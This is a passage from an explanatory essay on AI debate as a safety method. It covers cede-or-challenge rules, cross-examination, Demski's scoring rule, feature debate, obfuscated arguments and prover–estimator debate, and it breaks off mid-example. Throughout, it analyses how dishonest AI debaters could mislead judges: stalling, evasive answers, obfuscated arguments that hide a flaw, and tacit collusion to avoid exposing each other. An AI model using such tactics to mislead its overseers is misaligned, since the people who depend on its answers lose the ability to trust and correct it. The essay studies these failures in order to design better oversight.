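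The structured rules limited an argument to 250 characters, or about forty words. The honest debater could try to explain the switch to the judge in that space, but this did not work reliably. The judge also couldn't simply rule against anyone who was ambiguous, because honest debaters couldn't be fully precise within the limit either.

### To cede or to challenge

The rules that the team favoured at the end of 2019 work as follows.

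1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. At the same time, each writes an argument of two to four supporting claims.
2. Each debater then writes any number of objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters. An objection can attack one claim or the way the claims fit together.
3. If the limit on rounds allows another round, each debater must cede or challenge every objection to their own argument.
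4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of a new round. Whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its limit, the judge arbitrates. The judge looks mainly at the last round and decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection added or without it.

A toy debate about prime numbers illustrates the descent. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are eight. To support the nine, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10. The honest debater objects that there are four, and the next round is about this disagreement. The dishonest debater then claims that two of the five are between 5 and 10. The honest debater objects that there is only one, and the judge can now check this by counting.

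A debater who cedes an objection has to add it to their own argument. If the objection is minor, this does little harm. If it hits the central claim, the judge will read an argument that contains its own refutation. Challenging is riskier, because the debater may be staking the whole debate on that objection. In the 2018 game, a debater who changed position lost immediately. Under the 2019 rules, debaters can give up weak points and challenge only where they expect to win.

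The rules also don't allow "What do you mean?" as a reply to an objection. A debater who claims not to understand must still cede or challenge, and if the debate moves to that objection, the next round is only about it.

The weak point was the choice of which challenged objection to pursue. The team had not settled on a method, so they let the dishonest debater choose to make the test harder. A dishonest debater facing a fatal objection could therefore challenge it and then pursue a safer objection instead. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a different problem with choosing at random between the debaters' preferences. Dishonest debaters could repeat the same question whenever they got to choose, so the debate never reached a point that the judge could settle.

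Their remedy was to have both debaters say, after each round, whether they would give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, one is picked at random, and if neither is, the debate ends. If a win is worth 1 point and each choice deducts 0.05, an honest debater who needs four choices to expose an error finishes with 0.8. A dishonest debater who uses four choices on diversions and finds no error finishes 0.2 points lower than if they had made none. Unlike a penalty for feigned confusion, this rule penalises stalling without requiring the judge to decide whether anyone is sincere.

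### What a judge can infer from a ceded objection

If the debaters ceded every objection while rounds remained, judges were instructed to assume that each ceded objection would probably have succeeded in its own debate. Judges were also to assume that there were no other obvious objections they would have accepted.

Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this inference was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection, even a bad one, that offers a better chance. The honest debater should challenge the objection only if doing so gives a higher chance of winning than ceding.

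Suppose that the honest debater expects to win 80% of the time if the debate is decided on the bad objection, but 85% of the time after ceding it. The honest debater should then cede. The judge will assume that the objection would probably have succeeded, when it would have failed four times out of five. But if the judge takes that assumption seriously, ceding will hurt more than the honest debater expected, and challenging may become the better choice. The judge's correct inference and the debaters' decisions therefore depend on each other, a problem the team left unresolved. This is a real drawback of letting debaters concede with little penalty, because they will sometimes concede things that are false.

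Judges also had to assume that one debater was perfectly honest. This makes judging easier, since any proven lie decides the debate and any claim that both sides accept counts as true. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy under this assumption, it is the best way to play. But early in training, both AI debaters may be dishonest. Barnes and colleagues worried that a judge who rewards only complete honesty would give neither debater a reason to become a little more honest.

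Ordinary win-or-lose scoring also punishes a debater for admitting doubt. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that is 98% likely to be true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest answer looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano propose scoring probabilities by how much evidence the outcome provides for one debater over the other. On a logarithmic scale, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. Overstating confidence therefore loses the debater an average of 0.086 points.

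### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes wanted debaters to commit in advance to everything they might later need to say, but an argument can branch in too many directions for anyone to write all of that down. A conversation with Chelsea Voss, another researcher, inspired a solution called cross-examination, which saves a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement and lets the opponent question that copy later.

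Instead of making an argument, a debater may ask a question of up to 200 characters about an earlier statement by the opponent. The question goes to a copy of the opponent from just after that statement, and the copy answers without knowing what has happened since. The debater can put the question to perhaps ten separate copies, which cannot communicate, and choose one answer to show the judge, who does not have to read the others.

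Cross-examination exposes an ambiguity in the prime-number debate. Suppose the dishonest debater supports the false total of five primes up to 10 by claiming three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, both counts are right (2, 3 and 5, then 5 and 7), but adding them counts 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, the second count is wrong. The honest debater asks a copy of the dishonest debater which it meant, then attacks the addition if the copy includes 5 or the second count if it excludes 5.

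The same method works on the iceberg argument. If the copy meant only the ice, it has not shown that the total displacement increases, so the water need not spill over. If it meant the ice and the air together, it is wrong that both sink, because the air escapes. The copy is not told which part of the argument is under attack, so it cannot choose the meaning that best defends that part.

If the dishonest debater answers at random, giving each meaning half the time, ten copies will all agree only about 0.2% of the time (2 × 0.5¹⁰), so the honest debater will almost certainly have a contradiction to show the judge. If it gives one meaning 90% of the time, the chance of a contradiction falls to about 65%, but the honest debater can quote the usual answer and attack whichever part of the argument that answer makes false.

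Cross-examination also extends what debate can settle in theory. The original game covers PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. With cross-examination, Barnes and colleagues reach NEXP, a class believed to be larger, which includes problems whose solutions can be exponentially long. For an input of 100 symbols, a solution might have 2¹⁰⁰ entries, too many to write down or read. The honest debater can still ask separate copies about separate entries. Because no copy knows what the others were asked, their answers must either fit one fixed solution or contradict each other. The judge needs to see only the few entries that matter.

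This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the honest debater can predict the copies' answers. Barnes and colleagues hoped to meet the second requirement by running both debaters on the same network, so that each knows what the other knows. No real debater has unlimited computing power, however, and Barnes and Christiano later concluded that people can essentially trust only what realistic debaters have enough computing power to verify, partly because of obfuscated arguments.

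### Evasions that survive

These rules deal well with a debater who won't respond to an objection or who later changes the meaning of a claim. They deal less well with a copy that always says the question is badly framed, because such answers are evasive but consistent.

Barnes and colleagues suggested two responses. First, the honest debater can rephrase the question and, if the copy still won't answer, show the judge the exchange as an example of unhelpful behaviour. Second, if a copy refuses to say whether a claim is true, the honest debater can quote the refusal, so the opponent should not be able to use that claim later. The second response is stronger because the judge doesn't have to decide whether the confusion was real, but it doesn't help if the opponent never needed the claim. With the first response, the judge still has to tell pretence from confusion, and any penalty has to satisfy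 the same condition as in ordinary debate. The judge's task is at least somewhat easier here, since the copy is answering questions about its own words and can't easily claim not to understand what it has just written.

Disputes about the meaning of the original physics problem had a simpler remedy. By the end of 2020, debaters could ask a "question-definer", a person who knew about as much physics as the judge. The question-definer ruled on what the problem meant without seeing the debate or knowing the answer, so a debater could no longer gain much by calling the problem underspecified. But the question-definer did not rule on what the debaters' own claims meant.

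Inconsistency is also imperfect evidence of dishonesty. Suppose an honest debater words an answer carelessly 5% of the time. If the opponent asks ten copies, the chance of at least one careless answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the opponent may show the judge only that one. A reader commenting on the work of Barnes and colleagues also pointed out that a debater could ask something so obscure that even honest copies would answer it differently. The judge might spot this if the transcript showed how many copies had given the other answer.

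Training may also be unstable. A dishonest debater does best when its copies agree with each other but its opponent, which runs on the same network, can't predict what they will say. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock, paper, scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates can't coordinate in secret, and they lose if they make different moves. A team that always plays rock loses to paper, while teammates who each choose at random usually fail to match. The researchers think the cross-examination game has no equilibrium, so it is unclear whether self-play would ever converge.

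### What the trials measured

The team had to approximate cross-examination because it couldn't save copies of human debaters. If a debater's answer surprised the opponent, the two could return to the earlier statement, settle what it meant and replay the debate from there. This required some good faith even from the debaters assigned to be dishonest, since a losing debater could otherwise keep going back forever.

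The researchers also devised a version with two debaters on each side, but had not tried it when they described it. If a debater suspected an opponent of changing a meaning, the opponent's partner, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, would answer the same question. The accuser's partner would then guess who had given which answer, and a correct guess would win the debate. A reader pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any debater with less than a 50% chance of winning would gain by making an accusation, even a baseless one.

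Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they reported no success rate for the final rules, so it is unknown whether judges ever reached the 90% target. In these exploratory trials, a small group looked for failures and fixed them. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work. In August 2020, Barnes was still advertising for people good at deception to try to beat trained honest debaters, starting with a small pilot. Judges would have five minutes for the final round.

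AI debaters may not need the same restraints as people. A former competitive debater who has run some AI debates reports that the models are too eager to agree and have trouble adopting a debater's incentives. The comment appears below *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a forum post about what AI debate could borrow from American policy debate. This is an anecdote, and training a model to win could change its behaviour. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem how to add counterarguments and cross-examination to a newer protocol without losing its protection against obfuscated arguments.

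## A scoring rule that makes conceding free

OpenAI's 2019 rules let a debater concede an objection without immediately losing, but every debate still had one winner and one loser, so a debater who was behind could gain from trying anything that might work. In the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (listed in MIRI, 2021), Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a scoring rule to remove this incentive. He wanted a case for debate that didn't depend on factored cognition, the idea that people can settle a hard question by splitting it into pieces small enough to check, as in the prime-counting debate.

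Under Demski's rule, a debater can stop arguing without losing anything. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued against the rule in the comments on the essay, and Demski gave up most of his argument for it.

### One score per statement

Demski starts from Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that whenever an option would be terrible for people, there is some way to explain to them why. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. With a trustworthy source of defeaters, a person could fairly safely choose whichever option still looked best after hearing them. But developers can't create such a source just by training an AI to argue against options, because the AI would also learn to talk people out of good ones.

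He therefore assumes that bad defeaters have defeaters too. If an objection is misleading, some explanation will show the judge why, and if that explanation is misleading, another will expose it. Demski doesn't think Armstrong's conjecture is clearly true, but he argues for both assumptions on the grounds that it's hard to say what it would mean for an option to violate our values, or for an argument to be bad, in a way that nobody could explain to us. That may be right in principle, but the explanation also has to fit into a debate, and OpenAI's honest debaters could not reliably explain the switch in the iceberg argument within their character limit.

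In Demski's game, one debater opens with a proposal. The two then take turns until neither has more to say or a random draw ends the debate. After each turn, the judge assesses the new statement as if nobody were going to refute it. A debater scores:

- +1 for an apparently decisive defeater of the previous argument
- 0 for conceding, or for saying something unconvincing
- −2 when the opponent apparently defeats the debater's own argument

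In Demski's example, someone finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and recommends bringing donuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the first AI drops to −2 and the second rises to +1. The first AI replies that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The judge now sides with the first AI, which gains 1 point. The second AI loses 2 points and concedes.

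Both finish at −1, even though the kitten survived every objection. Training, however, depends on how each AI's score compares with what it could have scored by acting differently. The second AI would have scored 0 by conceding at once, so its objection lost it a point. The first AI would have stayed at −2 if it had conceded to the objection, so its reply gained it a point.

Scores accumulate, so earlier losses don't affect what a debater should do next. A debater on −2 has the same options as a debater on 0, with the same points at stake. In a win-or-lose debate, a debater who has told one lie usually has to keep defending it, because the whole result depends on the lie.

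### Why a defeat costs two points

Suppose a debater has just lost 2 points and can see that the opponent is right. Conceding adds 0 to the debater's score. A false reply that convinces the judge for the moment adds 1. The debate then ends with probability p. If it goes on, the opponent defeats the false reply with probability r, and the debater loses 2 points. On average, the false reply is worth

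1 − 2r(1 − p)

If p is 0.1, this comes to 0.28 when r is 0.4 and −0.08 when r is 0.6, so the debater should concede whenever r is above about 0.56. If the odds stay the same, being able to reply again after another defeat doesn't change this threshold, because the next false reply is a good bet only if this one is.

If the penalty for a defeat were only 1 point, the false reply would be worth 1 − r(1 − p), which is never below p. Even against an opponent who refutes every lie, a beaten debater would keep arguing, because the debate might end before the opponent can refute the reply. The table shows what a reply is worth under each penalty when p is 0.1.

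| Chance that the opponent defeats the reply (r) | Value if a defeat costs 2 | Value if a defeat costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 40% | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 60% | −0.08 | 0.46 |
| 80% | −0.44 | 0.28 |
| 100% | −0.80 | 0.10 |

If both debaters speak only when they have something honest to say and concede otherwise, a debater who gives a false reply is refuted almost every time and loses about 0.8 points. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and it reinforces itself because an honest opponent will concede to a true objection but not to a false one.

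Demski saw two other advantages. Developers could score each statement using only the judge's reactions to it and to the next one, and so train an AI to respond well to the current state of the debate without rewarding it for planning many moves ahead. They could also punish lying directly if they ever had a tool that detected it inside a model. In a debate where the two sides must defend different answers, one of them is supposed to lie, so punishing every lie would stop it from defending its answer. The scoring rule could lose this second advantage if the second debater must offer its own answer, because it may have to lie whenever the first has already given the best one.

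### The honest debater's risk

The formula applies whether or not the reply is true, so it also covers an honest debater who has heard a lie and is deciding whether to object. Objecting earns 1 point, but loses 2 if the liar answers with a convincing false rebuttal. If that happens 60% of the time, objecting is worth −0.08, and the honest debater does better to say nothing.

Shah pointed out to Demski that under the new rule, the first debater can open with a lie and the second, who sees through it, can concede for fear that an objection would meet a false rebuttal. Under ordinary win-or-lose scoring, the second debater would object, since a small chance of winning is better than none. Shah therefore thought the new rule produced worse behaviour than the one it was meant to improve on.

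Demski agreed that this was "really bad". The chance that an opponent finds and uses a false rebuttal would have to be below 50% in all cases, which he called a high bar. The essay states roughly the same condition as a ratio, with lying more than twice as hard as telling the truth. For a general guarantee, even the easiest lie must be twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation. Demski hoped the chance of a false rebuttal would be low among debaters who were already mostly honest, because a liar would fear a second refutation. When Shah asked why anyone should assume the debaters start out mostly honest, Demski had no reason to give.

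The judge would also have trouble noticing the failure, because the second debater concedes immediately both when it is deterred from objecting and when both debaters are honest and the first gives a good answer. Demski had already observed that early concessions in his game are not necessarily a sign of trouble, but that they leave developers with little training data from the later turns, where debaters would learn to answer dishonest objections.

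### When every argument has a convincing reply

Shah's next objection doesn't depend on the numbers Demski chose. Suppose the judge is so easy to mislead that every argument, true or false, has a rebuttal that will convince them. True and false arguments then both earn points until a rebuttal defeats them, so the scores don't distinguish between them. For any honest strategy, there should be another that sometimes lies and scores equally well, so no rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium. Shah expected that in such debates, either the first debater would say something and the second would concede, or they would rebut each other until time ran out and the last speaker would win.

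Even if an honest equilibrium exists, training might reach a different one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which keeps the scores zero-sum, therefore counts a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium gives correct answers to almost all questions.

Now suppose that arguments do run out, so the honest debater eventually makes a point that no false reply can rebut. If this happens within the length of the debate, the honest side wins. Shah argued that ordinary zero-sum scoring then already makes honesty the unique equilibrium. A beaten debater may keep arguing but will lose anyway, so there is no need to reward it for conceding.

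Demski wasn't sure that an honest debater could force an argument to end, because an opponent can ignore the honest argument and make a separate one. Suppose the honest debater shows that 2 + 2 = 4 by breaking it into smaller sums. The opponent says the answer is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. If the honest debater asks which step of the original argument is wrong, the opponent says the error could be anywhere in a huge argument, and the case for 5 proves there is one. The opponent can then defend 2 + 3 = 6 in the same way, and so on without end.

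Shah preferred rules that make each debater attack the other's claims. Demski replied that OpenAI's 2019 rules didn't fully achieve this, because they let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. Shah suggested following both sides' arguments in parallel, which would only double the work. This seems reasonable, though it still requires the honest side's argument to be short enough to finish.

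### What Demski and Shah conceded

Demski accepted that zero-sum scoring has an honest equilibrium, in which the first debater tells the truth and the second concedes, but he considered it very weak. If a convincing reply is always available, the second debater does no worse by lying and starting an exchange that either side might win. He agreed, though, that this problem arises only if the beaten debater can keep finding convincing replies, and in that case a judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one under his rule either. He added a note to the essay conceding that it contains little argument for preferring scores that don't sum to zero.

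Demski kept a more modest claim about training. Debaters who could find every convincing argument would have no particular reason to be honest, but debaters in training have not found them all, and false rebuttals may be harder to find than true ones. Shah agreed that this difference could make debaters honest in practice. But it would also make the −2 mostly unnecessary, as Demski recognised, because a debater who has trouble finding false replies can't keep arguing forever under any scoring rule. The difference might also shrink as debaters become more capable, which would be a problem for a method meant to supervise systems that know more than their judges.

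Shah gave up a separate claim, that Demski's assumption about defeaters already implied a form of factored cognition, in which every correct answer rests on a tree of smaller claims that people can verify. If so, Demski hadn't avoided relying on factored cognition. Demski's counterexample was the question of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. The true answer might be fish, but no available argument could establish it. Shah agreed that debate would never produce that answer. He said that by an honest answer he had meant one that debaters can support with arguments that eventually have no defeaters, which in this case is that nobody can know what Plato ate.

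### The case for opposed scores

Vojtěch Kovařík had already argued against rules like Demski's in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, and Demski's essay quotes the argument. Kovařík treats debate as a way to find hidden flaws in an AI's answers. A second copy of the AI earns 1 if it finds a flaw, and the first copy earns 1 if the second doesn't find one. This works only if each copy gains when the other fails.

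Kovařík's example is a rule that makes both debaters lose if the judge ends up confused, which should encourage clear arguments. But suppose a debater with an even chance of winning notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Explaining it carries a 10% risk of only confusing the judge. If the judge follows the explanation, the debater's chance of winning rises to 55%. Let a win score +1 and a loss −1.

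- If confusion means a draw worth 0, pointing out the flaw is worth 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.09 on average. Staying silent is worth 0, so the debater speaks up.
- If confusion means that both lose, pointing out the flaw is worth 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01, and the debater stays silent.

Demski accepted this example. His own rule has no penalty for confusing the judge, but Kovařík's more general warning still applies to it. Whenever the total score can vary, debaters have a shared interest in keeping it high, which can conflict with exposing each other's mistakes. Under Demski's rule, each successful attack adds 1 to one score and takes 2 from the other, so the combined score falls by 1. In the kitten debate it fell to −2, whereas silence would have left both AIs at 0.

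Demski says that if a convincing false rebuttal is always available, his game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player can gain by harming the other, but both end up worse off if both keep doing it. Two debaters who expect retaliation may refrain from harming each other even without an agreement. Kovařík and Carey describe the same incentive as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me".

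In the comments, Demski replied that this concern treats training too much like a negotiation between people. If training reinforces each move only for its immediate result, players in a prisoner's dilemma learn to harm each other, even if they would gain by cooperating. But his scoring rule needs training that looks further ahead than that. A debater that ignores the opponent's next reply would collect a point for every convincing falsehood, so the −2 has to affect what it learns. A debater that looks one reply ahead has enough foresight to be deterred by retaliation.

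Strictly opposed scores don't completely rule out cooperation either. A reader of *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* pointed out that agents with opposite goals can still work together if they disagree about the facts. Kovařík gave the example of a sweet that one person thinks is chocolate and an enemy thinks is poison, so both are happy for the first person to eat it. He expected such cooperation to be rare between two copies of the same model, which should start with the same beliefs.

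### When opposed scores lead to the truth

Even if both debaters have a strong incentive to attack, the truth may not win. Kovařík and Carey examined when it does in a simplified game they call feature debate. The world is a long list of features, each a number from 0 to 1. The answer to the question is also a number from 0 to 1 and depends on some of the features. Both debaters know everything. Each names an answer, then takes N turns, revealing the true value of one feature per turn. The model excludes lies about features because the opponent could point them out and the judge could check.

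The judge begins with accurate odds for the features and updates them on whatever the debaters reveal to reach an estimate. Each debater's score is how far the opponent's answer is from this estimate minus how far their own answer is. If the estimate is 0.7 and the debaters answer 0.6 and 1.0, the first scores +0.2 and the second scores −0.2.

If the quantity depends on at most N features, only the true answer is optimal. With even one more feature, this can fail. Suppose each debater has three turns (N = 3), and the quantity is 1 if four features all equal exactly 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that all four do equal 1. The honest debater reveals three of them, and the opponent uses its turns on features that don't matter. Since the judge gives zero probability to an unrevealed feature being exactly 1, the estimate stays at 0 and the error is 1, the largest possible.

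Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a longer argument than the other. Other questions lead to errors without favouring either side. Suppose each of four features is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the question is whether an odd number of them equal 1. Seeing three features doesn't help the judge, because the fourth is as likely to reverse the result as not. The judge's estimate stays at ½, both debaters do best to answer ½, and the error is ½ every time. A judge who thinks 1s are rare will instead feel confident throughout, but will switch between a confident yes and a confident no each time a 1 appears.

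The model can also reproduce stalling. Kovařík and Carey modify the question to include an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the estimate drops to 0, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. The exchange about Sally and the kitten has this structure. In a stronger version, each problem takes several turns to explain away. If each takes three, an honest debater with ten turns can deal with only three problems and has one turn left for the actual question.

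Developers could check for some of these failures by reversing the speaking order. The debater who speaks last has an advantage in this game, sometimes a large one. If the estimate would be 0.3 with one order and 0.7 with the other, every answer between them is optimal, and at least one of those answers must be 0.2 or more away from the truth. So if the order matters a lot, the debate is probably unreliable. But a debate can be unreliable even when the order doesn't matter. In the example with four features equal to 1, the estimate is 0 whoever speaks last, and it is completely wrong.

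Debate does better when arguments are independent pieces of evidence, such as replies from separate survey respondents, because the judge can then add up their strengths as log odds. Each debater uses its strongest arguments, the order of speaking makes no difference, and the remaining error comes from evidence that neither side had time to present. If the judge starts undecided and one side has arguments of strength 3, 2 and 1 while the other has arguments of strength 2 and 0.5, the first side leads by 1 after one argument each, a probability of 73%. With all the evidence, it leads by 3.5, or 97%. If the debaters present their strongest arguments first, the judge can also stop once the weaker side cannot catch up.

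Short debates can also give nearly correct answers when most features matter little. In another version, each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. If the whole quantity can vary by at most L, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^k, where k is √N rounded down. With L = 1 and sixteen rounds, the error is at most 1/16. These results are encouraging for questions where evidence adds up or its importance falls off quickly. A long proof or a computer program has neither property, since one wrong step can reverse the answer.

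### What the judge has to get right

The judge's one weakness in feature debate is forgetting that the debaters chose what to reveal. Kovařík and Carey left the study of judges with biased starting beliefs to later work. Demski imagines a worse judge, who wants an efficient route for a travelling salesman but approves any route that the AI describes as "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking its length. He admits that the example is a little absurd. He hopes that such a judge will recover once the opponent explains the mistake.

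Debate can settle fewer questions if the debaters have to use their turns to correct the judge. In the 2018 scheme, the judge accepts claims about enormous computations unless the other debater challenges them, which is safe only if at least one debater is honest. Demski wanted the judge to assess every claim on its merits from the start of training, when both debaters may be dishonest. Under that requirement, he could argue only that debate handles NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check, and not the larger class PSPACE.

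Win-or-lose scoring favours honesty only if an honest debater beats a lying one more often than not. The judge can believe false replies at first, as long as the honest debater has time to answer them. The advantage the truth needs also depends on the number of debaters. In Sornwanee's model, a slight edge in persuasiveness is enough when there are two debaters. With three, any two who back the same answer can present about twice as much evidence as the third, which outweighs a slight edge. All three then give the true answer if they mildly prefer the judge to be right, and a false one if they mildly prefer the judge to be wrong.

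Demski's rule needs the judge to favour the truth at each turn, because a convincing false rebuttal takes away 2 points immediately. Let t be the chance that an opponent convincingly rebuts a true statement, and f the chance that an opponent convincingly rebuts a false one. If a defeat costs k points, true replies are worth making and false ones are not when

1/(f(1 − p)) < k < 1/(t(1 − p))

The table again assumes that p is 0.1.

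| True statements rebutted (t) | False statements rebutted (f) | Penalties that work (k) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.23 to 11.1 |
| 30% | 50% | 2.22 to 3.70 |
| 60% | 90% | 1.23 to 1.85 |
| 60% | 60% | none |

Demski's penalty of 2 works only in the first row. In the second it is too small to stop the liar, and in the third it is large enough to silence the honest debater. No single penalty works in both the second and third rows, so a developer would have to know how easily the judge is misled on each kind of question and set the penalty accordingly. Measuring that requires questions whose answers the developer already knows, and how often the judge is misled may be quite different on questions nobody can check.

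## Prover–estimator debate and arguments too large to check

An honest debater may stay silent under Demski's rule for fear of a false rebuttal, but sometimes it has no objection to make. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build what they called an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can only say "I can't find the mistake", and a judge who accepts every unrefuted argument will treat that as a concession.

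### One false step in a thousand

A standard test quickly shows that a 617-digit product of two large primes isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Widely used encryption relies on how hard they are to find.

A dishonest debater says the number is prime. It splits the range that must contain the smaller factor into 1,000 intervals, chosen so that each seems equally likely to contain it, and claims that every interval is empty. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this from running the test, but can only guess which one.

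Suppose a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and the judge accepts any argument that survives one challenge. If the honest debater guesses the right interval once in 1,000 debates and wins only then, the liar averages +0.998. This overstates the honest debater's chances, because even the right interval contains far too many numbers to search.

Reversing the rule, so that the judge rejects an argument whenever the other side insists it has an error somewhere, doesn't help because a liar could then defeat any true argument. The honest debater would offer a proof that the test works, and the liar would reply that the proof must contain a mistake it can't locate. The judge could check steps at random, but a randomly chosen step always passes in the true argument and passes 99.9% of the time in the false one. To have a 95% chance of finding the false step, the judge would have to check 950 of the 1,000.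 Barnes and Christiano point out that with that much effort available, the debaters could write out their whole proofs and let a model trained to imitate a human checker read them.

They don't think the prime-number argument would work in practice, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. The arguments in their physics debates were harder to dismiss, and as far as they could tell, a liar could build one for every physics question they had studied.

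In formal logic, a liar can defend a false answer F by picking a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then claiming both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false: the first if A is false, and the second if A is true. The liar then splits each claim in the same way, using new statements whose truth neither debater knows. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

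Honest arguments about physics could look much the same. Barnes and Christiano drew parts of two such arguments, and each already had about thirty claims with less than half of it written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater on it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but an expert's suspicion may rest only on a feeling, gained from working through many physics problems, that one approach makes things messy. A layperson can't check that feeling step by step.

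### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the problem by making the first debater write out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version for uncertain judgements. In each round, the first debater states a probability for the next step, and the second either accepts it or aborts the debate and disputes that probability. The judge then examines only the disputed step.

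In one example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out a study and estimates that 75% of people would agree that the study has a clear methodological flaw. If the opponent disputes the estimate, human raters look at the study, and the model wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

In prover–estimator debate, the honest debater needs little more computing power than solving the problem alone would take, even if the opponent's computing power is unlimited. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. These guarantees cover any problem whose solution a person could verify by reading a full written argument of manageable (polynomial) length, provided small errors in the judgements don't add up to a large error in the answer.

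Settling one disputed step in the published protocol takes a constant but large number of human ratings, about 20 million even if an error in the judgements changes the final probability by no more than the size of that error. A tighter analysis could probably reduce this number, but the result is better read as a statement about how the required effort grows than as a plan for an experiment.

The larger drawback is that a debater defending a big program would have to write out in advance why every piece of it works. The 2018 game avoided this by expanding only the disputed branch, but this also lets a liar hide a flaw in the branches that were not expanded. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead studies protocols in which a single AI proves its answer to the judge, so no opponent can concede.

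### How prover–estimator debate works

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras return to debates that open one branch at a time, but change the second debater's role. Alice, the prover, answers a question and defends her answer. Bob, the estimator, only states probabilities.

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. The protocol draws yes or no at random using Bob's probability. Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
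2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She also breaks the claim into subclaims, with an agreed rule for combining them.
3. Bob states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how the subclaims depend on each other.
4. The protocol draws true or false for every subclaim using Bob's probabilities, and combines the results into a verdict on the current claim. Alice gains if this verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
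5. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong. It becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the current claim is true, and this decision replaces the random draw.

Alice's reward in each round is

w · a · (z − p)

where p is Bob's probability for the current claim and z is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. Alice's verdict a is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The weight w grows from round to round and reaches 1 in the last. Bob's score is the negative of Alice's.

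Now suppose Alice says that the 617-digit number is prime. Bob has run the test, so he puts the probability at 0. The draw comes out "not prime" and Alice gets nothing. She says that 0 is too low and presents her 1,000 claims about empty intervals.

Bob gives each claim a 99.9% chance of being true. If he treated the claims as independent, all 1,000 would be true in about 37% of draws (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). That would contradict his estimate of 0, and Alice would get 0.37w on average. So he adds that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every draw then gives "not prime", and Alice again gets nothing.

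Alice must now pick an interval. For simplicity, suppose the judge can settle any interval directly. If Alice says that 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 with probability 99.9% and loses 0.999 with probability 0.1%, which averages to zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. The liar earned +0.998 with the same argument when Bob had to find the flaw.

Bob can now say that the argument contains one mistake and that he has no idea where it is, instead of having to refute the argument or concede it. Alice gains points only by showing where his estimate is off, and she doesn't know where the mistake is either. She loses no points by admitting that his estimate is right, since "about right" scores 0.

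### Which true arguments survive doubt

A dishonest Bob can say the same thing about a true argument. Whether this helps him depends on how many parts of the argument must be false for its conclusion to fail.

Suppose Alice truthfully says that a well is contaminated. Under the agreed rule, the well counts as contaminated if at least five of nine water samples contain bacteria, and all nine do. The judge can test any one sample. Let the weight be 1 in the last round and 5/9 in the round before, and let the initial reward be (5/9)², or about 0.31.

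If Bob agrees with everything, Alice gets only the initial 0.31. If he puts the probability of contamination at 0, she loses that reward, but he must then say something about the samples.

- He can keep denying the contamination, which means saying that at least five samples are clean. If he spreads this doubt evenly, he gives each sample a 4/9 chance of containing bacteria. Alice picks any sample, the judge finds bacteria, and she gains 5/9, or about 0.56.
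- He can admit that the samples contain bacteria. They then imply that the well is contaminated, so his earlier 0 was off by 1, and Alice gains 5/9 × 1, again about 0.56.

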